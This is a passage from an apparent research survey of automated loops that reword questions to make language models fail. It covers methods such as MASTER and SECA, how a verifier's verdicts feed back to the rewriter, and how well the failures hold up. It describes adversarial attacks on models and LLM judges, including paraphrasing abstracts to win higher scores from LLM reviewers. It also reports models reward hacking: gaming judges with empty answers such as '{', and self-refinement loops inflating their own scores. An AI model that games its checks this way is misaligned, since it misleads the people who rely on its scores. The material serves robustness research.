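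A search for failures selects unusual texts, which adds another difference from the data used to validate a judge. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied this problem with judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Such judges usually agree well with people on their developers' validation data, but when the researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses covering different models, attacks and subjects, the judges often did little better than chance.

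Another automatic judge had already flagged all these responses as harmful, so they were harder to classify than a random sample. A verifier in a loop also receives a selected sample if it is given only the rewrites that look promising, as SECA's checker is. The results show that good agreement on ordinary data may not carry over to the output of an attack. However, judging harm is a different task from comparing two questions, and the results do not give an error rate for MASTER or SECA.

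Schwinn and colleagues also found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, and that averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Human checks of the loop's own output are therefore a more useful way to assess a verifier than agreement between models or validation on ordinary paraphrases.

MASTER's annotators checked the loop's own output, which is a strength of that study. But the 120 rewrites in the second check came only from GSM8K and MATH-500. For the harder AIME problems, where GPT-5 took over as both rewriter and verifier, Hou and colleagues report no human check of the verifier's approvals.

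## How verdicts are fed back to the rewriter

When the verifier rejects a rewrite, or the target model answers it correctly, the rewriter tries again. Designs differ in how much information the rewriter gets before its next attempt. More information may help it find real failures sooner, but may also reveal which changes of meaning the verifier misses. The table lists the main designs from least information to most.

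| Design | What the rewriter receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retries | Only the original text | Bethany and colleagues' system without feedback |
| Gate | An approved rewrite to reword again, but no verdicts | SECA |
| Fixed message | Whether the last rewrite passed each test | Static Deceptor |
| Category or score | Which of several outcomes occurred | MASTER |
| Written diagnosis | An explanation of the last result, turned into new instructions | Dynamic Deceptor |

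MASTER may belong between the last two rows. Its rewriter receives one of four verdicts and may also receive the verifier's written comparison of the two questions, since the rewriter's instructions call the message "the evaluator's output".

### SECA's gate

SECA's rewriter never learns what the checker decided. The search improves because the loop keeps the most promising rewrites and has the rewriter reword them again. Liang and colleagues state the goal as a constrained optimisation problem:

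maximise log P(y\* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, x is a rewrite, and SE is the checker's verdict, which is 1 if the two are equivalent. P is the probability that the target answers the rewrite with y\*, the wrong answer it is most likely to choose. X is the set of texts the rewriter can produce.

The search works as follows:

1. The loop starts with three copies of the original question as its candidates, and records the original as the best version so far.
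2. The rewriter writes three new versions of each candidate, nine in all.
3. The loop measures how probable the wrong answer is for each new version, and discards any that do not beat the best version so far.
4. The checker compares each remaining version with the original question, and the loop discards those it rejects.
5. The loop adds the approved versions to the candidates and keeps the three with the highest probability of the wrong answer. The top one becomes the new best version.
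6. The loop returns to step 2 until the log probability passes a threshold or 30 rounds are over.

Suppose the target gives the wrong answer 8 to "24 = 2p" with 2% probability. In the first round, one valid rewording raises this to 5%, and a version that changes the equation to 24 = 3p raises it to 90%. If the checker rejects the altered equation, the 5% version becomes the best so far, and the rewriter receives it along with two copies of the original. The rewriter isn't told that 24 = 3p was rejected, so it may produce it again.

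SECA can build on partial progress, such as the 5% version. The target still answers that version correctly almost every time, so MASTER would record only another correct answer.

A false approval does more damage than wasting one attempt. If the checker passes 24 = 3p, every later rewrite has to beat 90% before the checker reads it. A valid rewrite that raised the wrong answer to 60% would show a real failure, but the loop would discard it in step 3. The altered question would probably remain the best version and become the final result.

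Liang and colleagues set the stopping threshold at 1.0. If the threshold applies to the log probability, which cannot be higher than 0, it never stops a search, and every search runs for all 30 rounds. Testing one target on 100 questions took 8 to 16 GPU hours.

A gate requires every rewrite to preserve the original meaning, so the search cannot trade meaning for a better score. Sayeedi and colleagues use a gate in this way for programming problems. It blocks rewrites that change the answer, leave out limits or tie-breaking rules, or make the problem unsolvable, so that the generator "cannot win by breaking the problem". The generator could still win through faults that the gate does not detect.

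### Fixed messages and written diagnoses

Sultana and colleagues compared two ways of giving the rewriter more information, with up to eight rounds of feedback for each text. In Static Deceptor, the rewriter receives a fixed message after each attempt saying whether the target misclassified the text and whether the rewrite was similar enough to the original. The message doesn't suggest what to change.

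Dynamic Deceptor adds one model that explains the target's latest prediction and another that turns the explanation into new instructions for the rewriter. If the rewrite fails the similarity check, the models also receive that result.

The extra calls for diagnosis made Dynamic Deceptor nearly five times as expensive as Static Deceptor with GPT-4o, at an average of $0.070 per text compared with $0.015. The ratio was about the same with Llama-3-70B, where Dynamic Deceptor used an average of 0.117 GPU hours and Static Deceptor 0.025.

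When GPT-4o filled every role, diagnosis had a higher success rate than Static Deceptor on four of the five datasets and the same rate (75%) on toxic comments. The gain was large only on SMS spam, where the rate roughly doubled. The rate rose from 92.00% to 96.81% on hateful messages and from 63.10% to 65.48% on false news claims. With Llama, diagnosis did much better on toxic comments (86% against 60%) but worse on both spam datasets, where many of Static Deceptor's apparent successes were only fragments of the original messages.

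Even a doubled success rate does not make up for nearly five times the cost if the aim is to find the most failures for a given sum. The money spent on one Dynamic Deceptor search would pay for more than four Static Deceptor searches of the same text. Sultana and colleagues do not compare the two methods at equal cost, so more attempts with fixed messages might also have succeeded on some of the texts where only diagnosis did.

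### The gain from feedback and the gain from retrying

A rewriter that learns nothing from feedback can still succeed if it makes enough attempts. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of causing a failure, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of causing at least one. To measure what feedback adds, a tester has to compare the loop with and without feedback, using the same number of attempts.

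Bethany and colleagues did this with four automated fact-checkers and a limit of ten attempts per claim. In one version, the rewriter kept the same instructions throughout. In the other two, a second GPT-4o agent revised the instructions after each failed attempt. This agent saw the check results, including the similarity scores, for only the last attempt in one version and for all attempts so far in the other. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

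| Fact-checker | No feedback | Last attempt | Full history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

All three versions benefit from retrying, so the differences within each row are a better measure of feedback's effect. The full history added 10.24 percentage points on ICL, about a third of its total success rate there, and 4.42 points on Verifact, about a ninth. Most of the successes would probably have occurred without feedback.

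The smaller differences could be due to chance. Bethany and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the full-history version of ±4.0 points on ICL and ±4.3 on Verifact, based on 500 claims. But the percentages appear to be calculated only from claims the fact-checker had first classified correctly, about 356 for ICL and 412 for Verifact, so the intervals should be somewhat wider.

With those smaller numbers, the intervals on ICL are about 16% to 25% without feedback, 21% to 30% with the last attempt and 26% to 35% with the full history. Only the gap between no feedback and the full history is clear. On Verifact, the three intervals overlap heavily and together span about 31% to 45%. Because each version reworded the same claims, a claim-by-claim comparison would have been more sensitive, but Bethany and colleagues do not report one. They also ran each version only once, so the intervals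 do not include random variation between runs.

The versions with feedback also gave the rewriter new instructions each time, which may have made its attempts more varied. That variety, rather than the information in the feedback, could explain the gain on ICL. A version that revised the instructions without seeing any results would separate these two effects.

Part of the gain could also be false. The same checks guided the rewriter and determined which rewrites counted as successes, and nobody reviewed the successful rewrites by hand. If feedback led the rewriter to change the meaning in ways that GPT-4o missed, those rewrites would raise the success rate just as real failures would.

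### More streams or more rounds

Hou and colleagues varied the number of streams and rounds in MASTER, using questions from GSM8K. With ten streams of five rounds instead of the usual five streams of three, the test failure rate rose from 78.33% to 97.00% on Gemma 2 and from 64.00% to 88.00% on Llama 3. Going from one stream to five raised the rate a lot, and adding more streams raised it less. Most of the gain from adding rounds came within the first three or four.

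These results do not isolate the effect of feedback. The larger setting allows 50 rewrites per question instead of 15, so retrying alone should raise the failure rate. If every rewrite had the same independent chance of producing a failure, the rates at 15 attempts would imply rates of about 99% and 97% at 50. The actual rates were lower, as expected when some questions are harder to turn into failures than others. The extra attempts are therefore enough to explain the increase, although the results do not rule out an effect of feedback.

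Adding a stream gives the rewriter more attempts that start without feedback, while adding a round gives it another attempt and more feedback. It would be more useful to compare settings with the same total number of attempts, such as ten streams of one round and two streams of five. Hou and colleagues ran both of these settings but do not discuss such comparisons.

Even at equal budgets, rounds and streams differ in more than whether the rewriter sees verdicts. In later rounds, the rewriter also sees its earlier rewrites, which may help it avoid repeating them, and the target model's working, which may show where that model nearly went wrong. The most direct test of the verdicts' effect would keep this history and withhold only the verdicts.

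In the example of Marie's pizza order, the rewriter produced a valid version right after the verifier marked the previous one as changed. The verdict may have helped, but this is one example, and the rewriter might have produced the same version without it.

Retrying can also pick up mistakes that the target makes by chance. Hou and colleagues asked two targets the original GSM8K questions as many times as MASTER had queried them, at a temperature of 0.6 so that their answers could vary. The smallest Llama model answered 68.00% of the questions wrongly at least once, and the DeepSeek model 39.33%. MASTER's rates were higher, at 94.00% and 61.67%. The difference doesn't measure the exact effect of rewriting, because MASTER's rates are the same as in the main experiment, where the targets ran at a temperature of 0.

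### Learning what the verifier overlooks during a conversation

A rewriter that receives verdicts can learn what the verifier approves, which may include rewordings that change the meaning. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without getting better at the task the score is supposed to measure.

The effect does not require any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model edit college application essays while another scored them and suggested improvements. They started with 23 essays written by people and ran five rounds of editing, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for both roles. Three human annotators scored each version from 1 to 10 under the same criteria, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

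With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators scored the original essays similarly, but the judge scored the edited versions much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the gap was less serious.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay as an offline judge, which could not see the earlier conversation and did not influence the next edit. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. The researchers also varied how many earlier versions the editor and the judge in the loop could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores moved away from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three versions than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

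Pan and colleagues suggest that the editor and the judge, being the same model, shared weaknesses and moved towards text that both misjudged. The offline judge's scores fit this explanation poorly, because that judge was also GPT-3.5 and read the same essays. If the wording of the essays had exploited a fixed weakness in the model, the offline judge's scores should have risen too. It seems more likely that the other judge's scores were inflated because it could see the conversation.

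MASTER's verifier gets no record of earlier rounds, and SECA's checker compares each rewrite only with the original question, so neither should become more lenient as a conversation gets longer. MASTER's rewriter keeps a history, but only within a stream, so it has little chance to learn a pattern on one question and use it on the next.

A verifier with no memory can still have a fixed weakness, and the search can find it without learning anything. Static Deceptor's rewriter received only fixed messages, but its fragments still passed the Llama checker. The loop stopped and counted a success whenever the checker approved such a fragment and the target misclassified it.

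Judging an essay is also more subjective than comparing two questions. In Pan and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and the human annotators agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, the most clear-cut of the four criteria. Scores may likewise be harder to inflate when a model checks whether two mathematics questions are equivalent than when it judges the quality of an essay.

### Rewriters trained against a judge

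Reinforcement learning can make the problem persist across questions. It rewards a model for some outputs and adjusts the model to produce similar outputs more often, so a habit that earned approval on one question can spread to all later ones. A conversation in MASTER, by contrast, covers only one question.

Several recent systems use rewards to train rewriters. *RIDE* (2025) describes training a model to rewrite mathematics problems, with rewards from another model trained to rank questions by difficulty. The rewritten questions lowered the performance of 26 language models. Harder wording and a harder problem can both earn this reward, so the training also needs to check that the problem is unchanged.

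In *AR²* (2025), the rewriter turns a programming problem into a longer story. OpenAI's o3 judges whether the old and new problems are computationally equivalent. The rewriter earns an equivalence reward of 1 if o3 approves, and a further reward for changing the text:

diversity reward = 1 − s if o3 approves, and 0 otherwise

where s measures how similar the words of the two versions are. Both rewards depend on o3's approval, so the rewriter gains nothing from a change of meaning that o3 catches. If o3 misses one, the rewriter collects both. The diversity reward also pushes it towards texts that share few words with the original, and small changes of meaning are hard to notice in heavily reworded text.

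Rewarding a rewriter only for the verifier's approval would encourage it to copy the original question, since any correct verifier would pass an exact copy. *SAGE: Strategy-Adaptive Generation Engine for Query Rewriting* (2025), which is unrelated to the earlier SAGE, describes a similar problem in rewriters trained to improve search queries. They learned to copy the original query, which already gave good search results. The researchers added a penalty for exact copies, but such a penalty would still allow changes as small as a comma.

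*Which Loopholes Get Found?* helps predict which of a judge's errors a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an empty response, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each of 14 patterns, Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure before training:

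exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in each training step (256), p is the share of the model's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the expected number of responses with the pattern that are wrongly rewarded in each step.

The model learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. In a further test, the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than "{" (86% of the time versus 69%), but the model produced "{" several times as often and exploited it first.

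The same reasoning suggests how training might teach a rewriter to make errors. Suppose the rewriter changes a number in 1% of its rewrites and the verifier misses 10% of these changes. Suppose it also changes "always" to "often" in 5% of its rewrites and the verifier misses 20% of those. The verifier would wrongly approve the change to "always" ten times as often as the change to a number, so the rewriter would probably learn it first.

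Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned a reward by answering correctly. When a trick was accepted, it was therefore often the only rewarded response in its group, which gave it more weight in training. The same may happen to a rewriter trained against a strong target. If the target answers nearly all valid rewrites correctly, many of the rewarded rewrites will be ones that changed the question's meaning but passed the verifier.

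The comparison is limited because the judges checked answers rather than equivalence between questions, and because the model hardly ever produced the empty responses on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 original responses showed any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of the patterns to its earlier training data. Models trained without these examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Rewriters can change a question's meaning without such help, as the human checks by Chataigner and colleagues showed.

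High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent a judge from being exploited. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. A verifier's precision on a sample of normal rewrites may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a rewriter trains against it.

The problem also appears in other systems that repeatedly improve their output. *SpecBench* (2026) includes Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' earlier study of agents that optimise code. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score that guided the agent improved but its performance on the real task did not.

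### What the remedies cost

Testers can run a second verifier after the search without showing its verdicts to the rewriter. This takes one call for each recorded failure. On GSM8K, MASTER recorded failures by Llama 3 on 192 of 300 questions, so the check would take 192 calls. By comparison, the search had already used 4,860 calls on the 108 questions with no recorded failure, or 45 per question.

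The loop must stop when this second verifier rejects a rewrite. Otherwise the search would continue until it found a rewrite that both verifiers wrongly accepted, even if the rewriter never saw the second verifier's verdicts. The tester therefore has to record no confirmed failure for that question, although more attempts might have found a real one. The second verifier also needs to make different mistakes from the first.

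Even with more verifiers inside the loop, the search can still settle on a problem that they all misjudge. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a loop that repairs altered mathematics problems and has five judges verify each one. The judges check the problem and its new proof step by step, so they should catch more errors than a single quick comparison would. But all five work from the same prompt, so any fault in its criteria affects them all. Each check also takes five calls.

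Less detailed feedback tells the rewriter less about what the verifier misses. Judging by Bethany and colleagues' results, removing feedback altogether could lose anywhere from a small fraction to a third of the recorded failures, depending on the target. A tester could also tell the rewriter how the target answered but withhold the verdict on meaning. The rewriter would then use more attempts on invalid rewrites, because it could not tell that a change such as Marie's discount had altered the question.

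However, giving the rewriter less information does not always reduce bad rewrites. Static Deceptor gave its rewriter less guidance than Dynamic Deceptor and produced more fragments with Llama. Sultana and colleagues attribute the better quality of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites to its instructions, which specified the features to change. A diagnosis of the target's answer may therefore help the rewriter without revealing much about the verifier.

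A fresh context means that a model starts each judgment or rewrite without the earlier conversation. The verifier loses almost nothing this way, since it needs only the original question and the current rewrite, and shorter prompts are cheaper. Pan and colleagues' offline judge is the best evidence for giving the verifier a fresh context. The rewriter, however, loses the history that seemed to help on ICL and is more likely to repeat earlier attempts. MASTER's separate streams are a compromise: each starts fresh but lets the rewriter learn for up to three rounds.

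None of these measures stops a trained rewriter from keeping a bad habit, because the habit is in the model itself. Lyu and colleagues' method can be used to look for likely habits before training. They used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, to estimate how often the model produced each pattern. To do the same for changes of meaning, a tester would need to have people label a sample of rewrites by the kind of change, then plant changes of each kind and measure how often the verifier misses them.

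Blocking the pattern a model is most likely to exploit may only lead it to the next one. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, and each time the model went on to exploit another. Their exposure scores had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. A tester who corrects a verifier's worst blind spot should therefore measure the others again before training continues.

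## What the loops have found about the models they test

MASTER found failures in every model that Hou and colleagues tested, including models that did well on the original questions. Their main experiment covered five small models, with one to eight billion parameters, and allowed up to 15 rewrites per question.

| Target | GSM8K: original accuracy | GSM8K: failure rate | MATH-500: original accuracy | MATH-500: failure rate |
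|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 45.26% | 94.00% | 29.80% | 88.59% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 63.15% | 78.33% | 27.40% | 86.13% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76.42% | 64.00% | 29.20% | 79.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 83.09% | 61.67% | 83.20% | 62.74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 92.34% | 47.33% | 81.60% | 45.83% |

To estimate a target model's accuracy after the test, Hou and colleagues multiply its original accuracy by one minus the failure rate. For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, this gives 92.34% × (1 − 0.4733) = 48.63%. This is a worst case, because a question counts as failed if the model gets even one of up to 15 rewrites wrong. Someone who asks each question once, in their own words, should see far fewer errors.

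On GSM8K, the failure rate fell as original accuracy rose. Three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, had even lower failure rates of 22% to 35%. Hou and colleagues conclude that rewording seriously disrupts reasoning models, noting that the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, lost more accuracy than any other small target (51.24 points on GSM8K). But the DeepSeek model also started with more accuracy to lose than most, and its failure rate was slightly below that of Llama 3, which is not a reasoning model.

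MASTER also found failures outside mathematics. On 100 high-school computer science questions from MMLU, the failure rate ranged from 31.88% for Llama 3 to 88.10% for Llama 3.2. Guessing may explain part of the higher figure, because Llama 3.2 answered only 42 of these four-option questions correctly. If it could reliably answer 23 and guessed the other 77, it would get about 19 more right by chance. Nearly half of its correct answers would then be guesses that any rewording could change.

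### Competition problems

Hou and colleagues tested three stronger models on AIME 2025, with GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier. The competition has only 30 problems, so the failure rates they report come from small samples. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the strongest target, solved 26 of the original problems and failed 6 of those (23%) after rewording. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed 12 of the 24 it had solved (50%), and Qwen3-32B failed 9 of 15 (60%).

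With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 11% to 42%, 31% to 69% and 36% to 80%, and one more failure would raise a model's rate by 4 to 7 points. The strongest model is probably more robust than Qwen3-32B, but the order of the two weaker models could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues also did not measure how often these models would have failed if asked the original problems repeatedly, a test they ran only on GSM8K and MATH-500.

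### Failures without any rewording

That test matters because a search gives the target many chances to make a mistake. Even at temperature 0, a new wording can change how the target works through the problem, so it may get one of 15 versions wrong although none is harder than the original.

To estimate this effect, Hou and colleagues repeated the original questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K as often as MASTER had queried the target. They also took each rewrite that MASTER had recorded as a failure and asked it five more times. They ran both tests at a temperature of 0.6.

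| Target and questions | Failure rate, original wording repeated | Failure rate, MASTER | Correct answers when failed rewrites were asked again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, GSM8K | 68.00% | 94.00% | 47.13% |
| Llama 3.2, MATH-500 | 78.05% | 88.59% | 41.04% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 39.33% | 61.67% | 54.40% |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 42.02% | 62.74% | 46.46% |

Repeating the original question produced 64% to 88% as many failures as MASTER did. If the comparison is fair, rewording accounted for 11 to 26 percentage points of MASTER's failure rate, or about an eighth to a third of it.

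Even that may overstate the effect of rewording. Hou and colleagues do not make clear whether they repeated every question 15 times or only as many times as MASTER had needed before it stopped. The second design would favour MASTER. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the wording. A search that continues until the first failure will almost always record one, but repeating the question the same number of times would produce a failure only about two-thirds of the time. The repeats were run at a higher temperature, which makes chance mistakes more likely and may bias the comparison the other way.

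Many recorded failures do not recur reliably. When retested, the targets answered 41% to 54% of the failed rewrites correctly. Hou and colleagues take the remaining errors as proof of reproducible weaknesses, and an error rate of around 50% is high for questions that the target once got right. But they do not report how often the targets answered the original versions of these questions correctly at a temperature of 0.6, so the retests do not establish how much the rewording lowered accuracy.

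They do allow a lower estimate of how often the worst wordings cause errors. MASTER recorded a failure by the DeepSeek model on 61.67% of the GSM8K questions, and when the model tried the failed rewrites again, it got them wrong 45.6% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 28%, which is roughly the share of questions it would get wrong if asked each one again in the wording that had caused a failure, counting the questions with no recorded failure as correct. For Llama 3.2, the same calculation gives 50% instead of 94%.

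### Stronger evidence from SECA

SECA's results separate the effect of wording from the effect of repetition more clearly. Liang and colleagues tested the target model 30 times on the original question and 30 times on the final rewrite, at a temperature of 1 in both cases. The search chooses the rewrite by the probability of a wrong answer, so a single unlucky reply can't determine the choice. An attack succeeds if, in at least one try, the target chooses a wrong option and GPT-4.1 labels its explanation false or unfaithful to the question.

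On 218 MMLU questions, rewording raised the rate of success in making a three-billion-parameter Llama model fail from 48.20% with repetition alone to 80.29%. The rate rose from 63.52% to 81.24% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 10.19% to 36.86% on Qwen2.5-7B. Repetition alone therefore produced most of the failures on the Llama models but only about a quarter of those on Qwen.

Liang and colleagues also report single-try results for each subject. The table shows simple averages of these results over the 16 subjects. The GPT-4 figures come from only about 100 questions, and the others from 347.

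| Target | Original, one try | Rewrite, one try | Original, 30 tries | Rewrite, 30 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama (3B) | 4.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 18.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.6% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 33.6% |

The three OpenAI models almost never failed on the original wording, even in 30 tries. With the rewrites, they failed on 18% to 29% of questions on the first try. The other 29 tries raised that share fairly little, so these failures look like stable responses to a particular wording.

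A rewrite that changes a question's meaning could produce the same pattern, because a model that answers the new question correctly will repeatedly give an answer that is wrong for the original. The two annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the rewrites that SECA's checker had approved. GPT-4.1's judgment reduces this risk somewhat, since the model sees the reworded question and should not call a correct answer to it false.

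### Does the search beat ordinary paraphrasing?

A search that uses feedback is worth running only if it does better than writing many paraphrases without feedback. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, made this comparison with language models that review scientific papers. The attack rewords a paper's abstract to get a higher score. In each of 32 rounds, a rewriter receives the previous paraphrases with their scores and writes eight more. The system requires a BERTScore of at least 0.85 and limits how far perplexity can rise, instead of using a model as verifier.

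The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the papers were rejected manuscripts that these models had also scored poorly. On the ICLR conference's scale of 0 to 10, the original abstracts averaged 4.2. Paraphrases guided by earlier scores reached 5.2 to 6.4, depending on the rewriter, while the same number of ordinary paraphrases averaged 4.6. On the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6, the original score of 2.3 rose to 2.5 with ordinary paraphrasing and to between 2.9 and 4.8 with guidance.

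Kaneko concludes that feedback from the reviewer is important. However, the result given for the guided search is its highest-scoring paraphrase, and it is unclear from the description whether the baseline result is also its best or an average. If it is an average, some of the gap comes from choosing the best of more than 250 versions, which needs no feedback.

Scores from a different reviewer avoid this problem because that model was not used to choose the paraphrase. The original abstracts averaged 2.7 across the conferences. The chosen paraphrases scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with a different reviewer, so part of the gain was real and carried over between models.

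Three doctoral students also rated how well 64 abstracts kept their meaning, from 0 (completely different) to 2 (the same). Guided paraphrases averaged 1.7 to 1.8 and ordinary ones 1.5 to 1.8, so the search did not noticeably change the meaning more often. But with an average of 1.7, the meaning could still have partly changed in nearly a third of the abstracts, and a slightly stronger claim could be enough to earn a better review.

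Rewriting without a search seems to have much less effect. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had 11 open-weight models check scientific claims against a table or figure. When a language model polished the claims as a researcher might, for example by correcting grammar or improving flow, most models' accuracy did not drop significantly. When the claims were reworded more cautiously, nearly all the models became more likely to call them supported, which is partly reasonable because a weaker claim is easier to support.

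A search can also find failures without rewording the question. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, one method added at most three tokens to the end of each otherwise unchanged question. On five small open-weight models and three sets of questions, it found more failures than SECA's rewording in 12 of 15 comparisons. On one set of financial questions, it made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fail 63.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for SECA. Such a model may simply be unstable under small changes to its input, whether or not they are rewordings.

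### Fixed test sets with the same number of attempts

The number of attempts also explains much of MASTER's early lead over fixed test sets. GSM-Plus has eight altered versions of each GSM8K question, and GSM-Symbolic generates new versions from templates. Hou and colleagues kept only the versions whose answer was unchanged, which left 33 questions from GSM-Symbolic. In the first comparison, Llama 3.2 failed on 60.61% of these, compared with 93.94% with MASTER.

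Hou and colleagues then matched the number of attempts and set the temperature to 0.6. Llama 3.2's failure rate on GSM-Symbolic rose from 60.61% to 90.91%, or from 20 questions to 30, with no rewording. Its failure rate on GSM-Plus rose from 78.67% to 96.70%.

| Target | MASTER | GSM-Plus | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 94.00% | 96.70% | 90.91% |
| DeepSeek (8B) | 61.67% | 84.00% | 57.58% |

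MASTER's remaining lead over GSM-Symbolic is only 3 to 4 points, or about one question out of 33. GSM-Plus did much better than MASTER on the DeepSeek model. Part of that gap may come from temperature, because MASTER's figures are still from the main experiment, which used temperature 0.

### Whether failures carry over to other models

A rewrite that is hard for language models in general should also cause failures in models other than the one it was written for. Hou and colleagues tested this with the rewrites that four target models had failed. The last row of the table gives each model's error rate on ordinary GSM8K questions for comparison.

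| Source of the questions | Llama 3.2 fails | Gemma 2 fails | Llama 3 fails | DeepSeek fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewrites that Llama 3.2 failed | – | 31.56% | 21.63% | 17.73% |
| Rewrites that Gemma 2 failed | 68.09% | – | 33.62% | 27.23% |
| Rewrites that Llama 3 failed | 74.42% | 59.30% | – | 41.86% |
| Rewrites that DeepSeek failed | 72.97% | 61.62% | 40.00% | – |
| Ordinary GSM8K questions | 54.74% | 36.85% | 23.58% | 16.91% |

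The rewrites that Llama 3.2 failed were about as hard for the other models as ordinary questions. Error rates were 10 to 13 percentage points above the ordinary level on the rewrites that Gemma 2 failed, and 16 to 25 points above it on those that Llama 3 and DeepSeek failed. Much of Llama 3.2's 72.97% failure rate on DeepSeek's rewrites therefore reflects how often it fails anyway. The comparison is rough because each set contains only questions that its source model first answered correctly. Those questions tend to be easier than average, so the rewrites may have added more difficulty than these differences suggest.

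The models made similar kinds of mistakes. Hou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B sort the failures into types, and the four most common types covered 80% of cases. The most common was losing track of a multi-step calculation. Small models make this mistake on ordinary questions too, so the classification does not show which errors the new wording caused.

### Training on the failures

MASTER's rewrites can also be used to train models. Hou and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K's separate training questions and had Qwen2.5-32B solve the rewrites. They kept 3,678 correct solutions and trained Llama 3 to imitate them. Llama 3's failures under MASTER fell from 192 of 300 questions (64.00%) to 152 (50.67%). A second method, which trains a model to prefer good answers over bad ones, lowered the failure rate to 59.67%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

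The larger drop is probably real, but the rewording may not have caused it. Llama 3 was trained on thousands of worked solutions by a stronger model, which could have improved its mathematics however the questions were worded. Training another copy on solutions to the original questions would separate the effect of the rewording from that of the solutions, but Hou and colleagues do not report doing this. The same rewriter also produced the training questions and the test, so the model may have adapted to that rewriter's style.

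### Tests of more recent models

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* reports the newest loop results, which cover three versions of GPT-5 (nano, mini and chat), MiniMax-M2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models had to answer questions using a supplied passage, and an answer that did not follow the passage counted as a failure. A version of SECA that needs only the text of a model's answers made the models fail on 10% to 70% of the questions they had first answered faithfully.

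The highest rates, 47% to 70%, came from a set whose passages are deliberately false. On that set, a model fails if it gives the true answer. On the other two sets, the rates were 10% to 25% for four of the models and 40% to 51% for MiniMax. The researchers leave larger reasoning models to future work.

All these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which no published loop appears to have tested. Fixed tests offer some evidence about newer models, although one altered version of a question is a much milder test than the worst of 15. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 pairs of original and modified grade-school problems. Its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions, and its answers to 1.8% of the problems changed from right to wrong.

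In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The benchmark tests decoding as well as mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how those models would handle fluent rewording.

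*Magenta* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by testing models on one checked paraphrase of each AIME 2026 problem. On the paraphrases, K2-Horizon-375B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B's fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a difference of three. Both models solved every problem in both wordings when they worked with Magenta, a system that connects them to the proof-checking program Lean.

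## How missed meaning changes distort the failure rate

Even if a verifier rarely approves a question whose meaning has changed, many false failures can still enter the results, because the loop keeps trying new rewrites until the target appears to fail on an approved one. The distortion depends on how often the verifier misses a change in meaning, how many rewrites the loop tries and how often the target makes real mistakes.

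### How small errors add up

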